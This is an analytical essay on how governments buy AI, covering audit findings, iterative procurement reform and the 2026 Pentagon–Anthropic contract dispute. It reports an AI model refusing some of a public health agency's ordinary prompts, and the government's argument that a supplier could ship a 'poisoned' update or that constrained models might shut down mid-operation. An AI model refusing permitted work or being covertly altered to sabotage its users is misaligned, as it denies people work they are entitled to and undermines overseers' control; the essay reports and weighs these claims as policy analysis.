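Testing after purchase is also weak in the cities. Vendors often supplied no evaluation of how their systems performed in use. The vendor of one city's gunshot detection software neither shared results nor explained how to measure them, so city staff had to invent their own measures. Seven of the 19 employees thought vendors should do the monitoring. If vendors do not monitor their systems and the contract does not require them to, nobody does, which is the same problem of divided ownership that hurt HealthCare.gov.

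### AI that nobody asked for or reviewed

An agency can acquire AI without writing a requirement for it, as GSA did when its building-maintenance software came with a chatbot. GAO also cites medical software with AI features that Veterans Affairs ordered through an existing purchasing schedule. Buying this way gets new capabilities to staff quickly, but if the contract doesn't mention AI, the agency is at greater risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", in which a system becomes less reliable over time.

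In the cities, entire purchases can go through without review. Johnson and colleagues interviewed mostly technology staff between December 2023 and June 2024, and checked these accounts against cities' purchasing handbooks, policies and contract templates. They found three common ways around the formal process.

The first is price. Cities let employees buy things below a certain cost at their own discretion, often with a government purchasing card. One procurement director said these thresholds were a way to "triage risk" by treating the most expensive projects as the most dangerous. That makes some sense for buildings and vehicles, but a free chatbot can misinform a resident as easily as an expensive one. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, which could have exposed residents' information. The city's technology department often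 learned about cheap tools only after colleagues had bought them.

Cities also reuse, or "piggyback" on, contracts that other governments have negotiated. This saves time, but the city often accepts the existing terms without adding any of its own about AI. FEMA's planning tool had much the same problem. Finally, some AI is donated. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as philanthropy.

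Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments most often acquire AI outside the formal process. They interviewed employees and did not count purchases, so "most often" is an informed impression. Still, their finding complicates the view that AI purchases will repeat the old failures. Universal Credit and Phoenix failed even though they went through business cases, reviews and negotiated contracts. A city employee who signs up for a cheap AI service may skip all of those steps and accept whatever terms the vendor has posted online. Such a purchase puts much less money at stake, but it also makes it much less likely that anyone will write a safety requirement.

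Not every city allows this. One sends even donated technology through a central purchasing review. Three of the seven cities had set up separate AI reviews, which can cover free tools as well as expensive ones. These reviews work best where employees already have to register every technology purchase in one place, because reviewers can then find out about the AI.

Vendors also add AI to software that governments already use. Employees in several cities struggled to switch off new AI features in their office software, and they could not easily stop using the software. One city was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker in Zoom, the video-meeting service, so it stopped paying for Zoom.

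Britain's National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) also notes that common office software now includes AI by default and that suppliers build it into other products where users may not notice it. It lists pilots that drift into live use without proper controls as one of the main pitfalls. The guide is advice for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies, and it gives no figures for how often this happens. But it also reports that central government formally tried out Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, before many departments adopted it. Departments can therefore review AI even when it comes bundled with familiar software.

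### Questions that buyers asked too late

One city bought an AI chatbot without considering that it might give false answers. An employee told Johnson and colleagues that inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. False answers were a foreseeable harm, because chatbots were already well known for making things up.

The cities' ordinary technology reviews partly explain the omission. Reviewers commonly check whether software is secure, easy to use and compatible with existing systems. They seldom ask whether it works as claimed, because they assume that programmers have made conventional software work. With a learned model, they need to ask how often it is wrong and whether it performs as well on local data as it did in the vendor's tests. Some city employees did not know what to ask. Others asked for accuracy figures but could not tell which figures were good enough. Without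 a threshold, a city's accuracy requirement is still too vague to test.

Cities also find it hard to discover problems before they commit, because they often have to sign a contract before the vendor will give them access to the system. They seldom renegotiate it later. Three of the 19 employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract, but only after the AI had caused harm. This is the closest match to the prediction that buyers discover missing terms too late. Johnson and colleagues left out details that might identify the cities, and they do not describe these harms, so readers cannot judge how serious the harms were or whether better terms would have prevented them.

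Other requirements were missing because vendors refused the city's requests. Vendors cited intellectual property when they declined to fill in questionnaires about their systems, and three employees could not get accuracy figures broken down by categories such as demographic group. Under the argument from continuity, a missing requirement is a sign that the institution neglected it. In these cases, officials had elicited the requirements but lacked the bargaining power to get what they asked for, so training them to write better requirements would not help much.

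Officials have more power when they can refuse to buy. When a vendor told one city's technology director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she refused to buy the product. City policy required an AI review and backed her decision. In other cities, reviewers could not block purchases, and many went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. This difference supports the premise that requirements need a defender with authority, and it shows that a city can give an official that authority.

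### Accountability in British departments

The UK evidence on AI comes from surveys and hearings, and it concerns departments' general readiness more than particular contracts. In the survey behind the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), 37 per cent of public bodies said they had deployed AI, reporting 74 uses between them. The Public Accounts Committee reported that 70 per cent of the 87 bodies that answered were piloting or planning AI.

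Central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. This is an accountability requirement, because people cannot easily challenge a tool they have never heard of. By January 2025, public bodies had published only 33 records. That number cannot be compared directly with the 74 uses in the survey, since some uses may not need a record. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI in government, agreed with the committee that there should be more records and said that publication was speeding up.

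DSIT also told the committee that it was strengthening its controls on spending for high-risk AI. This could weaken the most important part of the argument that AI purchases will repeat the old failures. If a central office can withhold money until a department shows that a system is safe, it can use its power over the budget to defend safety. But the committee asked DSIT to explain how the controls would support safe use, and doubted that DSIT had enough influence over the rest of government.

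### Lessons that nobody wrote down

The argument depends on governments being slow to learn, and the evidence for that is fairly strong. GAO studied four agencies, and none of them systematically recorded lessons from buying AI. Officials said their departments' policies did not require it. The auditors checked and confirmed this, though some of the policies described learning lessons as valuable. The White House budget office had already told agencies to share what they knew about buying AI.

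Veterans Affairs kept no record of what it had learned from SoKat, the abandoned system for detecting signs of suicidal thinking, although it was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor, but they also left no written record for colleagues. FEMA then kept using the vendor for another 12 months, so staff elsewhere could have relied on the results without knowing about the weakness. FEMA has since retired the tool.

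All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation that they require officials to collect lessons. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee found that DSIT had no systematic way to gather lessons from AI pilots across government, though it was testing an online hub for sharing them. In *New UK report on Use of AI in Government contains exportable lessons*, Sanchez-Graells guesses that the committee's main conclusions apply to most countries. His guess deserves some weight because he studies public procurement, and the American findings match the British ones on this point.

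Carrying out the recommendations has been slow. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), received in May, the head of DSIT moved the date for a new approach to buying AI from January to September 2026. DSIT attributed its delays to staffing and reorganisation and said it would still deliver every recommendation in full. In June, the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026) noted that several of the committee's recommendations about technology suppliers were listed as closed, although the government had not fully carried them out. Similarly, the Universal Credit team had left most of its reviewers' recommendations unfinished in the months before the reset.

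### Scoring the predictions

In the table below, "borne out" means that investigators found the predicted behaviour in some real purchases, though it may not be typical.

| Prediction | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts do not state what the AI must achieve | Borne out | Maven's early contracts; elsewhere officials reported difficulty, which is weaker evidence |
| Contracts contain no duty to test AI in use | Borne out | FEMA's planning tool |
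| AI arrives without a request or a review | Borne out | GSA's chatbot and cheap or free tools in several cities |
| Buyers overlook foreseeable harms and discover missing terms late | Borne out | One chatbot purchase and three employees' regrets, with few details |
| Agencies do not record lessons | Borne out | Officials' statements and the written policies of four US agencies |
| A programme repeats the same omission in its next contract | Not borne out | Maven officials added requirements to later contracts |
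| Contracts omit safety and accountability more often than other requirements | Untested | Neither study compared types of requirement across contracts |
| The omissions harm the public | Untested | City employees reported harm, but nobody traced it to a missing term |

The predictions that did well concern careless purchasing in general. The two untested predictions matter most for judging whether leaving out a safety requirement will lead governments to deploy harmful AI.

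### Small samples and Maven's recovery

Thirteen acquisitions and 19 interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and they could make government look better or worse than it is. GAO chose Defense and Homeland Security partly because their AI purchasing was relatively mature. Johnson and colleagues found their first cities through professional contacts, and their sample leaned towards large cities, while employees in smaller ones were more likely to feel unprepared. Both samples suggest that the average buyer does worse than those studied. But both teams also asked officials about the challenges they faced, which encourages people to talk about what went wrong.

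Small samples can still show how a gap arises. At FEMA, GAO could trace how a deadline led officials to use an old contract that gave them no right to have the tool tested. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to take a random sample of AI contracts and count how many contain testing requirements, error limits and appeal procedures. They would also need to read ordinary software contracts from the same offices. If both kinds of contract have the same gaps, the offices have a general habit of leaving these terms out. If contracts for successful projects have the gaps too, the habit is a poor predictor of failure.

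Maven's recovery is a more serious objection, because an agency corrected the fault that was supposed to be permanent. Its officials brought in engineers, testers and security experts. They gave small contracts to several vendors and tried out the products before making larger purchases, and they made the requirements more precise with each round of contracts. GSA did something similar with USAi, a service that gives federal agencies access to several AI models. GSA reused contract terms that had worked before and began testing models for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts.

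Supporters of the argument can reply that what one programme learns does not spread to the rest of government. Officials at all of the agencies told GAO that they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the prediction to the claim that agencies will under-specify their first AI purchases and do better later. It also makes the problem look easier to fix, since an agency could use another's contract terms and test results instead of learning from its own mistakes.

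The evidence for Maven's recovery is also limited. It rests largely on officials' accounts of their own work, and the improvements they described concern performance, data rights and cost more than safety. Lessons applied in a later contract also don't help people whom the system harmed under the first one. The Department for Work and Pensions limited that danger when it rebuilt Universal Credit by starting with very few claimants. An agency that turns on an AI feature for every user at once can't limit harm in this way.

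## The view that governments write too many requirements

Other people who have worked on troubled government software blame the opposite fault, too many requirements. They argue that officials set thousands of requirements before anyone has used the system, and that each office reviewing the project adds its own. The builders then work through the list, and nobody learns until late in the project whether the system works. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, made this case in her 2023 book *Recoding America* and has since applied it to AI.

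### How the lists grow

Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, gives computer security as an example. Under a federal law, agencies have a menu of about 300 security controls, from which a competent team should choose the ones that suit its system. In practice, she writes, teams routinely have to implement all of them. A launch needs signatures from several layers of managers, few of whom can judge which controls matter. Any one of them can insist on the full list, which is the safer choice for a manager's career. Working through every control can add months or years to a project and takes time away from testing, which would do more for security. Pahlka uses the term "cascade of rigidity" for the way flexible rules harden as they pass down a hierarchy.

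Some of the listed requirements are not compulsory. In *How government can succeed in the digital age with Jennifer Pahlka*, a Niskanen Center interview about her book, Pahlka describes projects that failed because of technical requirements that officials and contractors wrongly believed were mandatory under government policy.

A UK parliamentary committee reached a similar conclusion in 2011. *A Reflection on Why Large Public Projects Fail* (Holgeid and Thompson, 2013) lists the six causes of failure that the committee identified, including over-specified security requirements and large, complex projects that struggle to adapt. The committee also named inadequate information and a lack of skills, so it did not attribute failure to excessive requirements alone.

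Even a short list of requirements can go wrong if officials settle it too early, because people often discover what they need by using something. *Agile Development at Scale* (Dingsøyr, Falessi and Power, 2019) describes a cruise company's $15 million booking system. About 60 per cent of its requirements changed during the 28-month project. One change let passengers pick a particular cabin instead of a class of cabin, which altered how the company ran its business. The sponsors considered the project a success, although it ran late and over budget. A contract that locked in the original list would have committed the company to many things it no longer wanted.

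Government buyers often spend years on lists of requirements. In 2020 Pahlka helped California's employment department with a backlog of pandemic unemployment claims. The department had been working on buying a new system for 11 years. Many employees understood the solicitation, but nobody knew how all the existing systems worked together.

A government software contract can be far too long and still be under-specified. Much of the text in such contracts describes how the system behaves, and it can run to thousands of lines without stating what must be true for claimants.

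### Buying software in small pieces

18F was a team of developers and designers within the General Services Administration that helped agencies build and buy software until the government closed it in 2025. Current and former federal employees still publish its guides. 18F's *Budgeting and overseeing tech projects*, written for state governments, recommends roughly this procedure:

1. The agency appoints a product owner, a government employee who works on the project full time and decides what the team does next.
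2. Officials take no more than 60 days to write a solicitation of at most 20 pages. It states the project's objectives and gives a dozen or more "user stories", which are short descriptions of what somebody needs to do with the software. The stories are examples, so the agency can replace them later.
3. The agency hires a small team. It spends no more than $2 million a year on any one contract and ends the contract within three years.
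4. The team works in "sprints" of a few weeks. After each one it demonstrates working software, and a government developer checks that the code is tested, secure, accessible, documented and ready to run.
5. The product owner uses what people say about the software to choose the next tasks. The public or staff must get something useful within six months.
6. If the work is poor, the agency stops assigning tasks to the supplier and hires another.

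The product owner needs real authority. In *Assign dedicated and empowered product owners to lead development efforts*, Jaquith, Rowland and colleagues say that this person should often refuse requests that don't meet users' needs, whoever makes them. They criticise governance boards that vote on requirements without knowing what users need.

18F recommends paying a supplier's team for its time, up to a ceiling, although reformers often speak of paying for outcomes instead of features and federal guidance already favours buying results. The contract's objectives still describe an outcome, and the supplier risks losing further work if it does not achieve it. Paying only for results would be harder in a benefits office, because the supplier does not control what employers report or what caseworkers do. 18F's advice also conflicts with the federal move towards fixed prices, and its case for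 small contracts relies partly on industry success rates that researchers dispute.

### Norway's pension programme

Norway's Public Service Pension Fund successfully built a large system while the pension rules were still changing. When work began in January 2008, parliament had not yet passed the reform that the software was for. The programme, called Perform, ran until March 2012, cost about €140 million and involved 175 people, including 100 consultants from five companies. *Key Lessons from Tailoring Agile Methods for Large-Scale Software Development* (Dingsøyr, Dybå and colleagues, 2018) reports that it finished on time and on budget.

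Twelve development teams worked on the same floor, demonstrated their software every three weeks and delivered it in 12 releases. Thirty employees from the fund helped define the system's requirements and set priorities. The three main suppliers began with separate task lists, which made overall priorities hard to see, so managers merged the lists.

The programme at first tried to describe every feature of a release in detail before building it. New rules and lessons from earlier releases kept changing the priorities, and staff wrote descriptions of features that nobody built. Staff switched to describing each feature shortly before a team started building it.

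Perform still involved a lot of planning. Its staff identified most of the roughly 2,500 user stories before the first release, then added to and reordered them as they went. They also kept some checks fixed. Testers from outside the development teams had to approve each release before it went to acceptance testing. They used special tools to compare the system's calculations with known correct results, including for simulated changes to 20,000 pensions. Perform is therefore good evidence for postponing detail, but not for starting without requirements.

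Six of the article's eight authors worked on Perform, and the success they report concerns budget and schedule, not how many pensioners received the right amount. Dingsøyr and colleagues' 2019 article provides some broader support, citing Magne Jørgensen's study of 196 Norwegian IT projects. In that study, projects using agile methods did better than others, even among large projects. But organisations choose their own methods, and capable ones may be more likely to choose agile.

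### When iteration was not enough

*Change the nature of what is to be governed*, a later chapter of *Adapting for Inertia*, compares New Zealand's use of both approaches on the same school payroll. The education ministry ran the first system, Novopay, as a single large project, which followed the government's rules for planning and approval, launched everything at once and failed badly. A later programme to replace the worst parts of Novopay split the work into small pieces and paid several suppliers for their time. Schools and politicians considered it a success, although it missed its budget and schedule.

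The method does not fully explain the later programme's success. The programme also had an unusually able chief executive, who worked around rules that would have hindered it and made sure it had the skills it needed before starting the main tasks. Her team could also learn from Novopay's mistakes.

California's new child welfare system shows that iteration may achieve little if nobody acts on what users report. In section 16501.9 of the Welfare and Institutions Code, the California Legislature called the purchase "agile" and said it required significant engagement with users throughout. Under a later version of the section, published by the legal database Counsel Stack, the project must use their feedback where possible without significantly increasing its cost, schedule or scope. The project is also far larger than 18F would normally advise. The California Office of Technology and Solutions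 Integration requested about $256 million for 2025–26 alone.

County social workers tested the system before its planned launch on 26 October 2026. The Marin County Board of Supervisors' *August 17 Letter to State Budget Committees* (2026) asked legislators to delay the launch by at least six months. The board said that testers had found some open cases shown as closed, and that faults they had reported in earlier rounds remained. It warned that reports of abuse could go uninvestigated. The letter is one side of a dispute, but if it is accurate, the project failed in its decision-making rather than its user testing. The letter does not blame agile methods, which Universal Credit's first team also said it used.

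### What this implies for AI

If AI safety follows the pattern of Pahlka's security example, agencies will require long compliance documents that don't specify which harm to prevent. A benefits office might require an impact assessment, a training plan and a description of the model, but set no limit on how many eligible households can lose their payments. Staff would spend their time completing the documents instead of checking stopped payments.

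Pahlka worries more that agencies will fail to use AI where it would help. She describes a health policymaker who told researchers, as guidance about AI spread, that certain programmes could not use "algorithms". Any calculation uses an algorithm, so the ban would have stopped ordinary data analysis, and officials eventually dropped it. She also notes that the post office has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, seemed to require that people be able to opt out of such systems and appeal against their decisions.

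Federal rules offer some support for the prediction about compliance documents. *Lost in (Machine) Translation* (Mittelsteadt, 2024) counted 15 new process requirements in the White House budget office's 2024 rules for agencies using AI. The office replaced those rules in 2025 but still sets no maximum error rate. Under its December 2025 memo on bias in language models, agencies must obtain from vendors at least an acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model or its data, resources for users and a way to give feedback, according to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. A vendor could supply all of these without showing how often its model misinforms claimants. Agencies may ask for more, including evaluations, but *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) notes that the memo allows vendors to evaluate themselves.

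These rules show what central officials ask for, not what ends up in contracts. Some purchases have too few requirements, such as the unrequested AI that GAO found and the cheap tools that city employees buy without review. Long documents may be a problem mainly in large, formal purchases. The prediction would be wrong if the longest AI contracts usually contained a clear limit on harm.

Reformers recommend much the same remedy for AI. In *AI in government*, Lewis (2026) advises agencies to define the problem before choosing a tool and to base purchases on outcomes. She wants clear objectives, technical and procedural guardrails, and continuing human oversight. She would start with pilots in lower-risk work, such as summarising documents or tracking applications. This is sensible advice for an agency's first AI project, but it does not cover how to introduce AI into decisions about who gets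 paid.

AI might also help to shorten the lists of requirements. In The AI Policy Podcast's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government for the AI Era* (2026), Pahlka discusses using AI to simplify complicated regulations. In ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*, she discusses New Jersey's 7,119 pages of unemployment insurance regulations and argues that AI cannot replace the political will to change them, because nearly every bad policy benefits somebody.

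However, written specifications could become more important as programming gets cheaper. Civic Tech Daily's *AI Will Write the Government Software. Who Writes the Spec?* argues that as AI makes code easy to regenerate, the specification becomes the asset agencies need to own. But AI also makes it easier to build a rough version, learn from it and throw it away, as 18F would recommend.

### Testing on people who need the money

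The main objection is that a team cannot discover a safety limit by trial and error on people whose benefits are at stake. Iterative development relies on users running into faults that the team then fixes. A confusing form may waste ten minutes of a claimant's time, but a wrongly stopped payment may leave her unable to pay the rent and lead to an eviction that a fix three weeks later will not undo.

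User feedback can also be misleading. The users of a fraud-detection tool are investigators, who may like a version that flags more people. A product owner who listens only to them, and not to the claimants they investigate, could reasonably conclude that nobody needs an appeal function.

Supporters can reply that teams do not have to experiment on anyone's income. They can use shadow running, in which the new system processes real cases while the old process still makes every decision, and staff compare the results. Perform's simulated pension changes served a similar purpose. The agency can then run a small, closely supervised pilot and make decisions reversible. For example, if an AI system recommended stopping a payment, the money would continue until an official had checked the case. Most mistakes would then cost the government money instead of leaving a household without it.

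This reply works well for faults that occur often, but rare faults require many more cases. If staff check a random sample of n cases and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/n. A pilot of 500 households with no errors therefore shows only that the system probably makes fewer than one error in 167 cases. To be equally confident that the system meets the benefits office's limit of one error in 10,000, staff would need to check about 30,000 cases and find no errors. They can check that many much more safely through shadow running than in a pilot.

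Staff also need to know the right answer in each case. Perform's testers did, because law and arithmetic determine a pension. It is harder to say whether a model was right to flag someone for possible fraud, and the old process may have made mistakes too. Shadow running cannot show whether officials will stop checking the system's recommendations once they trust it.

A trial can show how often a system wrongly stops payments, but not how many wrongful stops are acceptable, so someone has to decide that before the trial starts. Setting such a limit is compatible with the view that governments write too many requirements. 18F already requires every sprint's software to be secure and accessible, whatever else changes, and an agency could add a limit on wrongful stops to the same checks. Pahlka also writes, "We need constraints on the use of AI." Her argument is most convincing as a case for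 fixing a few limits on harm and leaving the design open.

### Where the two views agree

On this reading, Pahlka and 18F agree on much with people who expect AI purchases to repeat the old failures. Both groups think departments often understand their own work too poorly to say what they need. Both would consult front-line staff early and give a named official the authority to refuse a bad product. They would also expect some AI contracts to omit the harm that matters most.

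People disagree about whether more mandatory clauses would help. If nobody in a department is responsible for protecting claimants, a mandatory clause may be the only way to get a safety limit into the contract. But if Pahlka is right about how bureaucracies treat rules, each reviewing office will add to that clause, and the limit on wrongly stopping payments may become one item among 300.

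## The view that buying AI is a different kind of transaction

Both views described so far assume that the government decides what its software has to do. Some legal scholars who study public purchasing question that assumption. When the Department for Work and Pensions commissioned Universal Credit, its suppliers wrote software for a single customer. An agency that buys access to a general-purpose language model gets a product the supplier designed for the whole market. The supplier has already decided how the model behaves and which uses to forbid, and it may replace the model before the contract ends. On this view, the record of failed programmes is a poor guide to AI because it consists largely of systems that governments commissioned.

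Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023, according to Stanford University figures that GAO cites.

A general-purpose model exists before the agency buying it has stated any requirements. The agency can choose between products, adjust settings and restrict what its staff do, but it can seldom redesign the model. The typical failure would then be a finished product that does not suit the agency's work, rather than a half-built one that never launches.

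Scholars disagree about how much a contract can achieve in these conditions. David Rubenstein argues in *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) that federal purchasing could serve as a checkpoint, where agencies use their buying power to insist on safeguards. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Albert Sanchez-Graells doubts that public buyers have the expertise to regulate AI through their contracts, and he sees a conflict of interest because they also want to use it. Jessica Tillipman, in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), calls the current American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but "profoundly inadequate".

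Tillipman (2026) argues that the government has been unable to get adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards because it buys AI through commercial routes that were not designed for anything so complex. If she is right, an agency could know exactly which safety requirement it needs and still fail to get it, like the city employees whose vendors refused to give them accuracy figures.

### How the new terms affect requirements

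Suppliers have offered AI to the whole US government for almost nothing. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. Anthropic matched that price for Claude in an agreement covering all three branches of government, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. Such low prices make agencies more likely to under-specify their requirements. Reviews triggered by a purchase's cost may never start, as happened with cheap tools in American cities. Withholding payment also puts little pressure on a supplier that charged a dollar. A single central contract could give every agency good safety terms, but the officials who negotiate it cannot know whether a given office will use the model to summarise emails or to assess benefit claims.

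Most AI products come with a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do with them. An AI contract may therefore contain a safety limit the buyer never thought of, so a contract with no safety terms at all is less likely. But the policy mainly binds the customer. A ban on using a model for surveillance does not commit the supplier to any level of accuracy, so it would not help the cleaner if a model wrongly stopped her supplement. A long list of forbidden uses could also reassure officials that somebody has dealt with safety when nobody has considered their claimants.

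Suppliers write their rules for the general market, and those rules can be a poor fit for a public body. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A commissioned system would not have refused those prompts unless the agency had asked for that.

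A supplier can also change or withdraw a model that the agency has already tested. This makes under-specification more likely, because the contract has to cover versions that do not exist yet. The agency's exposure depends on who runs the software. Once Claude is installed on the Department of Defense's systems, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before they approve it. An agency that reaches a model through the supplier's own cloud service may have no chance to test a new version before it is used, unless the contract requires one.

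The most important difference is that people can use a general-purpose model for things nobody named at purchase. Suppose the benefits office buys an assistant to help caseworkers draft letters, and a caseworker starts asking it whether a claimant's excuse for a missing payslip is believable. The office now needs a limit on wrongly stopped payments, but its officials had no reason to write one for a letter-writing tool. Adding a function to a commissioned system usually means paying someone to build it, which gives the office a chance to ask what could go wrong. Agencies can attach safety requirements to each use rather than to the purchase, as OMB does with its duties for high-impact AI, but this works only if officials notice when a new use begins.

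Trials before purchase make under-specification less likely. DWP could not try Universal Credit before paying for it, because it did not exist yet. A benefits office can run several hundred old cases through a language model before signing a contract, and so discover requirements it forgot to include. Similarly, the Department of Defense's evaluators give Claude prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with baseline results, without Anthropic's supervision. Some cities, however, had to sign a contract before the vendor would give them access.

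An agency that can easily switch suppliers can demand better terms and escape a bad first contract. However, tests of one model reveal little about its replacement. An agency can also leave a supplier because it finds the supplier's safety limits too strict.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), the largest technology buyer in the US government, had a dispute with Anthropic over such limits. American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

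For some time the restrictions caused no trouble. After 18 months of vetting, the department cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had not regarded the restrictions as a security risk.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft wording for three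 months, while both sides spoke publicly about the disagreement.

An Anthropic executive added to the distrust by asking a contractor about its use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

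On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger in one case and as essential to national security in the other. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

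#### Each side's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also said that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told the department that the company set these limits because it knew how its models fail, not because it wanted to second-guess military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

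According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department held that it, and not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also feared the company could change the model's behaviour in a later version. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports this view from outside government, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of mission-critical AI should not reserve control over lawful military uses.

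The department's case is stronger on who should decide than on the danger of a sudden shutdown. In a democracy, there are good reasons for elected officials rather than company executives to set limits on the armed forces. But the restrictions on the department were only contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its policy or switching Claude off.

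#### The order to stop

About an hour before the deadline on 27 February, President Trump posted on social media directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Heavier users, such as the Department of Defense, had six months to phase it out. Soon afterwards Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours.

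Several civilian agencies switched quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi service. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. Removing Claude from systems built around it was harder. The Department of Defense gave its own units 180 days, and trade associations said some contractors would have to re-engineer their products. Tillipman notes that the military reportedly continued to use Claude in operations in Iran.

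The negotiations continued for a few days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about revised contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement.

#### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. Her case concerned section 3252 of the military code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had by then dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin concluded that the real motive was to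 punish Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. She blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny recounts that Judge Gregory Katsas held that the manipulator's motive does not matter. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". He also found that the department had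 excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the act as aimed at subversive and deceptive conduct, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

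On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Under the two rulings, the department may keep Claude out of its supply chain, but agencies may not carry out the president's wider ban.

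### When the seller sets the limit

The dispute is poor evidence that governments forget about safety, because the department considered two specific limits for months before rejecting them. In a memorandum quoted in an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the department accepted that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The executives in charge of Phoenix similarly knew that retroactive pay was a requirement and chose to launch without it.

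A seller's limits also depend on whether the buyer accepts them. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that usage restrictions are extremely common in technology contracts, and that a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. A small city is unlikely to change a supplier's policy, so whatever protection the policy offers will probably survive. The Department of Defense, however, can find a supplier with fewer objections. Supplier policies are therefore least dependable with the most powerful buyers, some of which put AI to its most dangerous uses.

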